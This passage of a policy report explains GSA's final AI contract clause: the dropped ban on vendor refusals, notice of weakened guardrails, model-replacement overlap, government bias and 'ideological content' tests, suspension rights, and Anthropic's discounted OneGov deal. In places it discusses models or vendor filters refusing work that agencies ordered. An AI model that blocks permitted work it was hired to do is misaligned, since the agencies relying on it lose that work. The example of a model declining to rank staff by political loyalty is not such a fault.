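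The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava points out, so the agency may hear about a change only after it is made. If a contractor installs a new version and discovers two weeks later that it reveals personal information more readily, the agency could have used that version for three weeks before the contractor had to report the change. President Trump's June memorandum is stricter for national security systems, where a company may not materially change an AI system without the government's approval.

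An agency may have chosen a product partly for its safeguards, so the notice requirement makes more sense now than it did in the March draft, which also banned refusals.

As written, the duty to give notice does not cover a vendor that makes its guardrails stricter. The vendor would have to give notice of a new filter that blocks more requests only if the filter also degraded the model's performance. If the filter stopped work the agency had ordered, the agency could reasonably say that performance had degraded. A vendor can avoid this argument by sending a notice anyway.

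When the contractor plans to replace a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side. The overlap should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. This gives the agency time to check whether the new version refuses requests that the old one answered, before a refusal interrupts someone's work.

The clause also has a version of the March draft's requirement to summarize intermediate steps. For agentic systems, the summary covers recorded steps such as which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. These records might show that the system sent a sensitive request to a more cautious model. They would reveal less about a refusal the model learned in training, and the clause includes a caution that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning."

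### Government tests and the right to suspend use

The government may run automated tests on a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government." Zava notes that the government can test the system as the contractor has configured it for its users. Such a test covers the filters and standing instructions around the model, which a test of the model alone would not.

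GSA doesn't explain what counts as ideological content, according to Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), who told Will that the phrase could mean "very different things to different people." The uncertainty also affects refusals. If an agency asks a model to rank employees by political loyalty and the model declines, saying that would be unfair, an official could call the explanation unsolicited ideological content. A short refusal without a moral explanation would give the official less to object to, but the words "other factors" would still let an agency measure how often a model refuses.

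The contractor now has to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty. This is a milder duty than in June, when the contractor had to ensure that the model was truthful and nonpartisan. A contractor that fails one of the government's tests can therefore still argue that it met its obligations.

A vendor that wins that argument may still have its product suspended, because the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." In June, GSA tied suspension to performance problems and let it last until the vendor had dealt with them. An agency that dislikes a vendor's filter could now stop using the model without proving a breach. But this power differs from an "any lawful use" term because it doesn't let the agency make the product do more.

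Ending a contract for a vendor's failure costs the vendor more, because it may have to pay to decommission the system. The June draft promised a cap on these costs, written notice, and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The October clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected order, so a vendor would owe at most $100,000 on a $400,000 order. A known cap is easier to price into a bid than an unknown percentage, but a bill of that size could still hurt a small reseller.

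### The three versions compared

The March draft restricted vendors' limits most directly, through both its license and its ban on refusals.

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| License scope | "Any lawful Government purpose," for the length of the contract | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order | No change from June in Will's account |
| Refusals | Banned if based on the vendor's "discretionary policies"; no duty to retrain | Ban removed | No return of the ban in Will's account; notice of weakened guardrails within seven days |
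| Precedence | Over conflicting terms of the contractor or its AI supplier | Over conflicting policies and commercial agreements | Over conflicting policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, with exceptions |
| Who is bound | Schedule contractors providing AI, and arguably those using it; answerable for their AI suppliers | GSA contractors whose language models process government data; suppliers in four roles | Contractors selling the government products with language models; subcontractors that handle government data |
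| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to stay truthful and nonpartisan | A duty to ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" to be factual and objective; tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |

### What changed for the document tool's seller

The 200-person company that sells the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) a document tool running on another developer's model is still covered. GSA now names document tools, and the developer counts as a subcontractor because the VA's files pass through its servers. The company must therefore pass the clause on to the developer, even though it cannot negotiate the developer's click-through agreement.

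But the seller should be much less likely to be caught between the two. If the license is still limited to the order, the VA can't demand every lawful use of a tool it bought to analyze documents, and the developer's usage policy probably allows that work. The seller can also point to its "best efforts" in choosing the developer. That may also help with the neutrality rules, since the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that companies using others' models can't guarantee those models are neutral.

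GSA made another allowance for sellers that depend on someone else's model. If the developer retires the model, the seller must tell the VA within five business days of learning of the retirement, and must make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available. The seller does not have to promise 30 days of overlap between the two models, because only the developer could provide that.

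The seller could try to avoid dealing with the developer by running an open-weight model on its own servers. The model's publisher would not handle the VA's data and would not need to accept the clause. The seller would still have to check the model's origin, and some open models have licenses that forbid certain uses.

### Reactions to the final clause

Most of the public reaction concerned neutrality and data. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had criticized the March draft, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of "unbiased AI principles" from most of the text. She told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. If asked, contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles.

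Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT expected the "really scaled-back version" to do much less harm. He still thought an administration could pressure vendors by broadly interpreting the duty to be accurate and objective. McSherry of EFF agreed that the government should test models for bias, which she called a significant problem. She objected to putting bias and "unsolicited ideological content" in the same sentence, because an agency could label a viewpoint ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor.

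That concern seems justified even though the clause is milder than the drafts. An agency can suspend a model without proving that it is biased, so an official who dislikes its answers may never have to defend a definition of "ideological." A vendor that depends on government sales might adjust its model before anyone asks. The weaker wording does make it harder to punish a vendor through formal termination.

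Tillipman was also pleased with a new definition of "Government Usage Context," which resembles a test she had proposed at GSA's July listening session. The definition covers records that are created when the government uses a model and that reveal, alone or in combination, something nonpublic about how the government works. For example, a surge in requests about a company might suggest that an agency was investigating it. The definition could make usage policies harder to enforce if the clause limits what vendors may do with such records, because vendors would also look at patterns of requests to detect forbidden uses.

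Ross Nodurft, executive director of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade association of technology companies, saw "many improvements" but said several parts could still discourage companies from selling to the government. The group was still studying the clause's implications. Palantir and Nvidia, which had both criticized the June draft, did not respond to Will's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment.

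### Anthropic's October 27 agreement

GSA expanded its OneGov agreement with Anthropic on October 27, eight months after it announced the company's removal from civilian purchasing. Federal agencies get 40% off Claude model usage, pay only for what they use and have no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). The deal replaces Anthropic's $1 promotional offer, which the company had extended by a month, to the end of October.

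Anthropic's relations with civilian agencies had recovered well before this. Wilkinson describes them as apparently solid despite the lawsuit with the Pentagon, and points to a contract that the Department of Health and Human Services awarded the company without competition. That department includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose refused prompts the government kept citing in court.

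The reported terms cover price but not whether agencies must follow Anthropic's standard usage policy, a version negotiated for the government, or neither. If new orders include GSA's clause, as purchases of a language model through GSA contracts generally should, the answer will depend partly on each order. If an agency bought Claude to summarize medical research, Anthropic's two bans could remain in place because they don't conflict with that use. If an immigration agency bought Claude to monitor millions of Americans, the order would probably override the surveillance ban, and Anthropic would have to object before accepting it.

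The pricing also affects each side's leverage. An agency that pays by use and has promised no minimum can move its work to another model without wasting money on unused licenses. That weakens Anthropic's position in a dispute over a refusal, but also weakens the case for a broad license, because an agency that needs a use Claude doesn't allow can buy another model for it. OpenAI moved to the same kind of pricing in September under its own new OneGov deal.

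Pay-by-use pricing makes costs harder to predict, though. The research firm Gartner has warned that customers can't easily see how vendors count and bill for tokens, the small units of text that models process. An agency that switches on short notice may also have to rebuild the software it connected to Claude.

### The Schedule update and formal rulemaking

GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, after a webinar for contractors on October 26. There is no public confirmation yet that GSA met that date. The clause will bind existing Schedule contractors only after they accept the modification, so it will take effect for them over weeks or months. There is little public evidence so far of how agencies apply the clause, and no reported case on whether a vendor's usage policy still applies under a particular order.

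The first practical disputes may be about model replacements rather than refusals. On September 30, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on November 30 and recommended a newer one. Zava uses this example to show how a company that builds on someone else's model can lose it at a time the developer chooses. The 61 days' notice left enough time for a 30-day comparison if the company selling the product to an agency passed the news on promptly.

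Formal rulemaking had not begun when Zava wrote on November 27. In the meantime, GSA accepts feedback through the website for its regulatory overhaul. It doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison with the June draft.

Pressure is also growing for a government-wide rule on a different AI issue, agencies' use of AI to evaluate bids, which no federal purchasing rule yet governs. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in late October that industry and legal experts wanted the council responsible for the Federal Acquisition Regulation to set standards for it.
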